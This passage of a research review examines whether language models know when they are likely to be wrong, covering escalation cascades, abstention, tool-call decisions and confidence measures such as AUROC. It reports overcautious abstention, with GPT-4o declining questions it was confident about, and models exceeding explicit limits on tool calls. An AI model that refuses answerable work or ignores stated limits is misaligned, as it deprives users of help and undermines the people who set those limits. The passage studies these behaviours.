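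We might expect two models with quite different designs to make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this on grading text against written criteria. The cheap judge, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The fallbacks were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three language models that reason before they answer. Human raters had labelled the 5,003 items, which came from seven benchmarks.

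Jev's confidence looked suitable for a gate, but the language models usually shared its most confident errors. On yes-or-no criteria, Jev's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 and an ECE below 0.10. On criteria with several levels, its confidence ranked its errors better than chance in six of seven groups. On the 12 most confident errors from each of those seven groups, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent of Jev's.

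A cascade can beat its fallback only by keeping correct answers that the fallback would have gotten wrong, and there are few of these when the models make the same mistakes. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the best cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by 1.5 points, but it did worse in six of the nine groups. No cascade with these fallbacks gained more than 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen on the test items, more reasoning effort or a different presentation of the criteria. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated nearly all of the confident errors.

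Shared mistakes limit cost savings much less than they limit accuracy gains. If two models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, escalation never fixes a wrong answer or spoils a correct one, so the cheaper model can answer everything. In seven of the nine groups, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

Some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the labels. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The result also varies between cheap judges. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, 86.5% of confident errors were repeated. But its cascades had little room to improve for a different reason, because it was often already the most accurate judge. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that designers aim for models that are right where language models are wrong.

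### How escalation differs from retrieval

Escalation does less harm than retrieval when the second model is much stronger. On SIB-200, escalating to the larger model changed 3% to 5% of all answers from right to wrong, while adding Wikipedia passages did so for 8% to 16% in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The ranges overlap on other data, since escalation did this to up to 9% of answers on MMLU-ProX-Lite and passages from the small pools did it to as few as 2%. Where such harm is rare, a gate mainly saves money.

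An escalation gate can also save proportionally more than a retrieval gate, because a weak model's answer costs a small fraction of a strong model's, while answering without retrieval can take four fifths as long as answering with one passage. A mediocre confidence ranking can therefore be useful for escalation even if it would be useless for retrieval.

Escalation and retrieval also differ in how easily a gate can predict that the second answer will be wrong. The strong model often fails on the questions that are hardest for the weak one, while a failed search may have little to do with how hard the question is for the model. A retrieval gate can also check the passages before the model answers.

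An escalation gate has to predict whether the large model will succeed from the question and the weak model's response. Warren and Dras trained a tiny model to make this prediction from the question. Its AUROC was 0.72 on MMLU, where subjects vary widely in difficulty, but between 0.48 and 0.58 on the other four datasets. Its ECE was below 0.03 on all five.

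## When the model itself decides, does it act on what it knows?

When a model decides for itself whether to answer or get help, it tends to act on its confidence, but only loosely. Its choice also depends on misleading cues in the question, the wording of the prompt and habits from training. Poor choices about when to get help are therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell what it knows.

In the experiments so far, an outside rule used the score to make the decision. In this section, the model makes the decision itself. Researchers who study metacognition, the ability to assess and manage one's own thinking, distinguish monitoring from control. Monitoring means judging one's own state, such as how likely an answer is to be right, and control means using that judgement to choose an action. A model with good monitoring and poor control would judge its own state accurately but fail to use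 that judgement when choosing what to do.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a test in which animals can skip a trial if they are unsure. Each model first answered every question alone. It then played a game with a teammate, starting with a record of how the teammate had done on 50 earlier questions. The model could answer each question in the game itself or pass it to the teammate, and the aim was to maximize the team's number of correct answers. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones.

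A model could do fairly well by delegating whatever looks hard, without using any internal signal. Ackerman therefore measured how closely each model's decision to answer tracked its earlier correctness, using partial correlations to remove the effect of visible features such as topic, length and human-rated difficulty. Many models had a positive correlation, and newer ones tended to do better, but the highest was only 0.3. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer (how widely it spread its probability over the options), the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5.

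Even ideal use of a weak signal would leave these figures well below 1, and the AUROCs of the models' token probabilities were only 0.50 to 0.75. Suppose a model is right half the time, has a score with an AUROC of 0.70 and delegates the lower-scoring half of the questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the correlation between answering and being right is 0.29. The correlation of 0.3 could therefore come from a model that makes good use of a mediocre signal.

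Entropy is a better test of control because the result doesn't depend on how accurate the signal is. If entropy values followed a bell curve, a strict cutoff would give a correlation of about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.5 suggests that even the best model only partly used its signal. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since the models changed nearly 30% of their answers between the first test and the game.

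Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used delegation to beat both its own solo score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their better member. One reason is that models misread the visible cues. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

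Some models also hardly delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering, and Ackerman suspects this comes from their training.

### From confidence to abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured confidence before giving the model the option to abstain. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and got 63.7% right. When the researchers repeated the questions with the option to abstain, the model answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%.

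Confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions. An increase of 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. In a regression with all predictors on a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its subject matter or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

Even so, GPT-4o left much of the signal in its confidence unused. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, only 5.4 points above its original accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its confidence on a separate set of questions. If its confidence scores were bell-shaped and had the same AUROC here, an outside gate could keep the same number of answers and about 94% of them would be right. Even with an AUROC of 0.70, about 79% would be right.

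The prompt may explain part of this gap. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so GPT-4o had a reason to abstain unrelated to its confidence. GPT-4o's preferred answer also changed on 18% of the questions.

To test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention, the researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without interference, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

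Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But abstaining was one of the options, and Gemma always picked the most probable option, so the measured shift in confidence is very close to the decision itself. This makes the 67% less informative. The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but it doesn't cleanly separate being sure of an answer from being reluctant to abstain.

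In a further phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, and the researchers varied that threshold from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on the threshold and on its earlier confidence. But it was far too cautious. With a confidence of 80% and a threshold of about 46%, it still abstained half the time. Given the same prompt, Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

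The models also acted on a weaker signal than token probability. Their stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet in all four models tested it helped predict when they would abstain, even after controlling for token probability.

### One sentence of doubt

A model can respond strongly to a confidence signal without using it on the right questions. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped nine open models just before the end of their reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The models then chose whether to answer or call a tool. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the sentence of doubt raised the rate of tool calls, by a median of 20.6 percentage points.

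The researchers then counted how many of the decisions changed by an inserted sentence were well targeted, meaning that the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong unaided, or switched to answering one it had got right. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points better than chance.

The test is hard because every question got the same inserted sentence, which gave no information about any particular question. To do well, a model had to follow the sentence on some questions and go against it on others. A model that always followed it would score exactly at chance, however well it knew its own limits. Without an inserted sentence, in 17 of the 18 combinations the models called the tool more often on questions they had got wrong, but the median difference was only 5.6 points.

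### Too many calls and too few

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) compared tool calls with a much more precise estimate of what each model could do alone. They had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without tools, then gave it a Python interpreter and counted its calls. The problems came from GSM8K and from AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder problems.

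Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that the models misjudge what they know. They inferred this from the tool calls and never prompted the models to estimate which problems they could solve. The easy problems were also mostly school arithmetic and the hard ones mostly competition mathematics, so the type of problem may also have affected the number of calls.

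In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks, measuring judgement and behaviour separately. Each model first named the tools a task needed and later carried out the task with tools available. The table covers the 398 tasks, such as translation or summarising, that should need no external tool. Figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool | Said none was needed but used one | Completed correctly |
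|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2 | 58.5 | 38.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.1 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 44.7 | 14.5 | 42.0 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.7 | 41.3 | 22.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 46.5 | 9.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.3 | 18.6 | 7.3 | 96.0 |

GPT-5 recognised nearly all of these tasks as ones it could do without tools, but used a tool on about two fifths of them anyway. Its tool calls alone would make its self-knowledge look much worse than it was. On 31.9% of the tasks, GPT-4o did the opposite, wrongly saying that it needed a tool and then managing without one.

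Models also used tools too rarely. On the 310 tasks that required external tools, every model's list of needed tools had an average overlap of at least 96.6% with the correct list. For the tools the models actually used, the overlap ranged from 55.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 97.2% for a reasoning version of Qwen3.

The last column of the table suggests that some of the extra calls may not have been mistakes. Seven of the 18 models avoided tools on more than 40% of the tasks that should not need them, and six of those seven completed only 59% to 61% of the tasks correctly. Of the 11 models that used tools more often, ten completed 83% to 96%. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the tools helped. But Li and colleagues used the kind of tool involved to decide which tasks needed no tool, and didn't check whether each model could do those tasks unaided.

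### Other reasons for a bad choice

Training can produce excess calls even when a model's self-knowledge is accurate. It often rewards only the final answer, with no penalty for calls, so even a small gain in accuracy justifies a call. Under such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. When Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call for correct answers, calls fell by 67% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy changed by only about one point.

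Zeng and colleagues also trained models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over solutions with many, which cut one model's calls by 82.8% and raised its accuracy. They interpret this as making the model's view of its own knowledge more accurate. But the training rewarded fewer calls directly, so it could have worked without changing that view.

The lack of a penalty for tool calls doesn't fully explain why the models used the tool, because having it often lowered accuracy on problems they already solved reliably. Even if only accuracy mattered, the models should have answered those problems without it. They may have overestimated how much the tool would help.

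In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate the need for a tool from its usefulness. They asked seven models to describe people, things and other entities from real chat logs, with and without web search, and scored the descriptions' factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The table's "random" column estimates the score if the model had searched just as often, but at random, and is calculated from the scores for never and always searching.

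| Model | Never search | Always search | Share searched by choice | Random, same share | Model's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

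GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did better than chance at choosing when to search, but GPT-5.5 did not. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so their choices don't show whether they could distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activations. These were usually better than a model's own statements at predicting whether the model needed help, so some of the error comes from statements that don't reflect information in the activations. Classifiers trained to predict whether the tool would help were much less reliable.

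Knowing when a model needs help isn't enough if it uses the tool badly. On a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, Mistral scored 0.51 when it decided for itself whether to use a calculator, which it did 5% of the time. When the need classifier decided, calculator use rose to 43% and the score fell to 0.43.

Most of these prompts did not state a cost for calls. But stating one does not reliably fix the problem, since Wu and colleagues found that models responded unevenly to prices and often exceeded explicit limits on the number of calls.

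Saxena and Upadhyay offered models a free expert and told them it always returned a correct answer, to remove cost and doubt as reasons not to use it. The models still answered 19% to 96% of the questions themselves, depending on the model and question set. Overconfidence or a habit of answering could explain this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar tendency to act in 17 models that carry out tasks. Their accuracy averaged 80.6% when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back.

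Models sometimes decide badly because they misjudge their own chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate that chance and to decide whether to take on tasks where failure was costly. The decisions were roughly rational given the estimates, but every model was overconfident, so many of the decisions were poor. The researchers could trace these poor decisions to poor self-knowledge because they had collected both the estimates and the decisions.

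## Which evaluation is the better test of self-knowledge?

Direct measurement is the better test of self-knowledge, provided that researchers rule out other ways of predicting a model's mistakes. To test a gate, it is better to measure decisions. Neither test can replace the other, because a gate can work well without using self-knowledge, and even perfect self-knowledge may not improve a model's decisions.

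### The case for testing the score directly

The accuracy of a gated system depends on how retrieval changes the model's answers as well as on the score. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and has a score that perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If retrieval never corrects a wrong answer, the gated system is no more accurate than one that never retrieves. If retrieval always leads to a right answer, the gated system is no more accurate than one that always retrieves. But if retrieval corrects every wrong answer and spoils every right one, the gated system is 100% accurate, compared with 50% for always retrieving or never retrieving.

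The rule that uses the score can also hide how good the score is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a question five times and each answer counts as a vote, weighted by its score. Four responses give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer. If the right response scores 2 and the others score 1 each, the score ranks them perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. If one of the wrong responses scored the 2 instead, the ranking would be much worse, but the same answer would win.

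AUROC and ECE avoid these problems because they need only the model's answers, the scores and an answer key. This supports the advice of Moskvoretskii and colleagues to measure self-knowledge separately.

### The case for testing decisions

An AUROC doesn't show whether a score is good enough to act on. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a system withholds doubtful answers to cut its error rate to 5%. It loses less than 5% of its right answers only if the AUROC is at least 0.95, far above the published values.

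AUROC also gives every ranking mistake the same weight, whatever its consequences. In an invented example, two scores each rank 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The first puts 20 wrong answers at the very top and ranks the rest perfectly. The second puts 20 right answers at the very bottom and ranks the rest perfectly. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but the second is better for choosing which answers to publish, and the first is better for choosing which questions to look up. If a system publishes only the 80 highest-scoring answers, 75% of them are right with the first score and 100% with the second. If it instead looks up the 80 lowest-scoring questions, all 80 had wrong answers with the first score, but only 60 did with the second.

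Testing scores on decisions also reveals which ones work only on average, like the constant score, or only on easy questions, like the confidence scores that failed on specialist medical questions. An average AUROC over all the medical questions could have hidden that failure.

### Gates that look only at the question

A good downstream result doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to decide whether to search, based on 27 features that a system can use without consulting the model about the question. The features fall into seven groups, including how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the people and things in the question, how often their names appear in a large text collection, and the type of question. They used the same Llama model, search method and question sets as the benchmark by Moskvoretskii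 and colleagues.

Only one group contains a form of self-knowledge. It uses Llama's stated confidence about individual people and things, collected in advance, so it is not independent of the model.

On each question set, the best single-group gate came within 1.4 percentage points of the best uncertainty-based gate. The single-group gates generally searched more often, but they needed one model call per question, compared with 1.2 to 2.0 for the uncertainty-based gates. Marina and colleagues conclude that features of the question can replace uncertainty estimates while requiring much less computation.

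The table covers the two sets on which the gates kept a good share of closed-book answers. "Gain" is the gate's accuracy minus the accuracy expected from searching for the same share of questions at random, in percentage points. The random baseline is calculated from the accuracies of never searching and always searching.

| Gate's signal | Natural Questions, accuracy (%) | Searched (%) | Gain | TriviaQA, accuracy (%) | Searched (%) | Gain |
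|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 50.6 | 58 | +3.1 | 65.0 | 22 | +2.0 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.2 | 81 | +2.6 | 64.0 | 26 | +1.1 |
| Popularity | 49.8 | 92 | +0.6 | 63.2 | 15 | 0.0 |
| Frequency in text | 49.8 | 96 | +0.4 | 63.2 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Question type | 49.6 | 88 | +0.6 | 64.0 | 29 | +1.2 |

On Natural Questions, the question-based gates nearly matched the others' accuracy, mainly by searching almost every time. Compared with random selection at the same search budget, their choice of questions added at most 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500, while the uncertainty-based gates gained four to five times as much. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. But on TriviaQA, the type of question was as useful as agreement between the model's own samples, so even a gain over random selection does not prove self-knowledge.

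Combining the features raised accuracy on MuSiQue to 12.2%, compared with at most 10.6% for the uncertainty-based gates. But the combined gate searched for every question, presumably because one of its features rates the retrieved passages. This gate may be useful for deciding whether to use the passages, but it can't reduce the number of searches.

### How a high AUROC can mislead

A high AUROC can also come from something other than self-knowledge, most simply from mixing easy and hard question sets. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one set and 30 of 100 in another, and a score depends only on the set, with 0.9 for every question in the first and 0.3 for every question in the second. The AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.81 when the sets are combined, and the ECE is zero. The score would even pass a downstream test. A gate that used it to choose 100 questions for search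 would choose the whole hard set, which contains 70 of the 80 wrong answers, while a random choice would reach 40 on average.

Reporting the AUROC for each set separately prevents this. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use its combined AUROC as a headline result because accuracy ranges from about 40% to over 80% across its four groups of questions. Much of a combined AUROC would therefore reflect how well the scores rank the groups.

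Questions within a single set also differ in ways unrelated to what happens inside the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well these differences alone predict correct answers. They gave each question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which turns text into a list of numbers but stores very few facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

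They then made these shortcuts harder to use by testing on subjects absent from the training questions. For Mintaka, they also removed questions with only two possible answers, which are easier to guess. The table compares the encoder with a probe on Llama's own activations, before and after these changes.

| Question set | AUROC, small encoder | AUROC, probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 |
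| Mintaka | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 |

On ParaRel, a probe with an AUROC of 0.89 was only 0.06 ahead of an encoder that had no access to Llama. After the change, the probe's AUROC was much lower, but its lead had doubled. Seo and colleagues treat the lead as the part of the score that reflects self-awareness. The lead probably overstates self-awareness, since a larger encoder might predict more from the question alone.

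The control can be even simpler. On synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that a rule based on the number of digits and operations predicted the need for escalation as well as disagreement between ten sampled answers did. They had initially accepted the sampling result as a success. On GSM8K, however, the disagreement score clearly beat the number of reasoning steps in the reference solution.

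These controls can also remove too much. The classifier on the small encoder learns from Llama's past results that Llama is weak in, say, history. A person who knew they were weak in history would have some self-knowledge, but the control removes this kind of knowledge, along with everything else an outsider could learn from the same record. The control leaves only privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's correctness that only the model's internal state provides.

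### Predictions by another model

A stricter test for privileged knowledge compares a model's predictions of its own mistakes with another capable model's predictions of them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well as either model, which weakens the comparison.

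Xiao and colleagues' other results are stronger evidence that one model can judge another's answers well. They trained Qwen3-8B on records of which answers eight models had got right and wrong. Given a question and Llama 3.1 8B's answer, it predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when they trained it only on Llama's record. They conclude that predicting correctness is mostly a general skill that models learn from such records, and that it needs little introspection. With an error limit of 5%, a system could also keep more answers by using the trained predictor than by using Llama 3 70B's own token probabilities.

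Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparing predictions on all questions can hide a model's privileged knowledge of its own correctness. They trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict either the same model's correctness or another model's. On complete question sets, they found no reliable advantage for self-prediction. But on about 80% of the factual questions, any two of the models were both right or both wrong, so a probe could predict one model's correctness from signs of the other's.

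The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but the advantage closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUROC. Mathematics questions showed no advantage. Selecting questions this way probably exaggerates the effect, because any sign of the other model's success leads to a wrong prediction. Still, the consistent difference between facts and mathematics is good evidence that models have a small amount of privileged knowledge about facts.

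These questions also matter most for an escalation gate, because they include every rescue and every harm. Ashuach and colleagues found much lower AUROCs on these questions than on the full sets, so a high overall AUROC can overstate how well a score performs where the decision changes the answer.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, including for mathematics. It reports probe results showing that models represent a kind of difficulty that differs systematically from human judgments and depends on how the model generates its answers. Predicting that a question is hard is therefore different from predicting that it is hard for a particular model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that probes trained on trivia worked on other kinds of factual questions. This makes it less likely that the probes relied on shortcuts specific to one question set,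 but they could still have relied on a general signal of how obscure a fact is, which would also carry over.

### The same question, many answers

Difficulty drops out completely if researchers compare several answers to the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits an AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

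Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. Most experiments have only one answer per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC depends only on comparisons between problems.

Bulut showed that such an AUROC can be high without any information about the attempt itself. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers in a public collection only by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, and the AUROC was 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that reads a model's activations after its first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem.

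Whether this counts against a score depends on what the score is for. P(IK) depends only on the question, so all attempts at a question get the same score, and the AUROC within a question is always 0.5. P(IK) therefore can't help choose among several answers to a question, but a retrieval gate may need only the chance of success. Zhou and colleagues found that token probabilities separated questions better than they separated answers to the same question, across all five models and all four measures tested. For P(IK), the fairer control is to compare it with a question-only predictor or another model.

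### Usefulness at every level of risk

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that lies between the two kinds of evaluation. It rates a score by the decisions the score would lead to, but needs no retriever or second model. They call it Euro, for expected utility renormalized by the oracle. The oracle is a score that always distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

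The measure assumes that a system uses an answer if its score exceeds a threshold $u$, and otherwise withholds it. As with the cutoff for keeping a closed-book answer, the threshold comes from the stakes. Each right answer that the system uses earns $1-u$, and each wrong answer that it withholds earns $u$. Euro is the total as a fraction of what the oracle would earn:

$$\text{Euro}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, used}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, withheld}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

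AUC-Euro is the average Euro over all thresholds $u$ from 0 to 1. Suppose a model is right half the time and always gives a score of 0.5. The system uses every answer when $u$ is below 0.5, for a Euro of $1-u$, and withholds every answer otherwise, for a Euro of $u$. The resulting AUC-Euro is 0.75. A score that gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong answer 0.25 has a higher AUC-Euro, 0.94, but the constant score has the better ECE, 0 compared with 0.25. Because an uninformative score can reach 0.75, AUC-Euro does not measure the share of possible improvement that a score achieves.

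Subramani and colleagues tested six models on exam questions (MMLU), calls to software tools (APIGen) and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers (SciTLDR). Their method, ACUTE, trains a classifier on a model's activations. The table compares one version of ACUTE with the probability of the model's output, both raw and recalibrated. Each cell gives the calibration error, measured by a smoothed ECE that needs no bins, followed by AUC-Euro.

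| Score | MMLU | APIGen | SciTLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.17, 0.72 | 0.22, 0.53 | 0.15, 0.66 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0.07, 0.79 | 0.02, 0.78 | 0.08, 0.77 |
| ACUTE | 0.08, 0.81 | 0.06, 0.88 | 0.09, 0.78 |

On APIGen, recalibration alone raised AUC-Euro by 0.25 without adding information about individual answers. The gain was this large because the stakes determine the threshold. ACUTE raised AUC-Euro by another 0.10, despite three times the calibration error, because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones better. On the summaries, ACUTE added almost nothing.

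Like AUROC, Euro counts withholding a wrong answer as a success even if no retriever or stronger model could have corrected it. The comparison also doesn't show where ACUTE's advantage came from. The baselines were all versions of the model's output probability, and a classifier on activations may partly be recognising types of questions or tasks.

### Reporting both kinds of result

A study of a gate can report both direct and downstream measures. Each of the six measures below leaves out something that at least one other covers.

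| Measure | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the model's own correctness, by question set | Whether right answers score higher than wrong ones | Whether a second answer would help |
| ECE on held-out questions | Whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right | How well the score ranks answers |
| AUROC for benefit | Whether the score ranks questions by how much retrieval or escalation helps | Scores that are most useful in the middle of their range |
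| Gain over a budget-matched baseline | Whether the gate chooses questions better than chance | Whether the gain comes from self-knowledge or from features of the question |
| Share of headroom captured | How close the gate comes to perfect choices | Whether the possible gain is large enough to matter |
| Total cost, including the first pass | Whether the gate saves money or time | Whether the answers are any better |

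The AUROC for a model's own correctness is more informative when compared with the AUROC of a question-only predictor, and the gain is more informative when compared with the gain from a question-only gate. Ackerman applied a similar control to behaviour in the Delegate Game.

AUROC for benefit is a suitable measure only if the benefit rises or falls steadily with the score. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that escalation helped most on questions of intermediate difficulty, and proposed escalating moderately uncertain questions instead of the most uncertain ones. A score could work well for choosing those questions even if its AUROC for benefit is close to 0.5.

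The share of headroom captured puts a gain on a scale from a simple baseline to perfect choices. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, the gate's lead over random selection in average F1, divided by a perfect gate's lead, is

$$\frac{0.483 - 0.459}{0.523 - 0.459} = 0.375.$$

The gate therefore captured up to 38% of the possible gain over random selection. If its different prompts and extra model call added 0.015 everywhere, as they may have done for GPT-5.5 on 2Wiki, the share would be 14%. Using always searching as the baseline instead of random selection gives 29%.

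Other published figures are mostly no higher. With a cap of two passages per question, Dong and colleagues report capturing 30%, 25% and 4% of the headroom over the best simple policy in three of their Wikipedia settings. In Marina and colleagues' experiment on Natural Questions, the gate based on agreement between samples captured 14% of the headroom over always searching, and the popularity gate captured 2%. A share means little when the headroom is only a point or two, because a few lucky answers can change the share completely.

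A gate can be too expensive to use however good its score is. Pishehvar and colleagues consider a gate that samples $k$ answers from a small model and escalates a fraction $r$ of questions to a large one. They show that it is cheaper than always using the large model only if one large-model call costs more than $k/(1-r)$ times as much as one small-model call. With ten samples and 30% escalation, that price ratio must exceed 14.3. At the list prices of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the ratio is eight, so ten separate calls to Haiku would cost more than sending the question straight to Fable.
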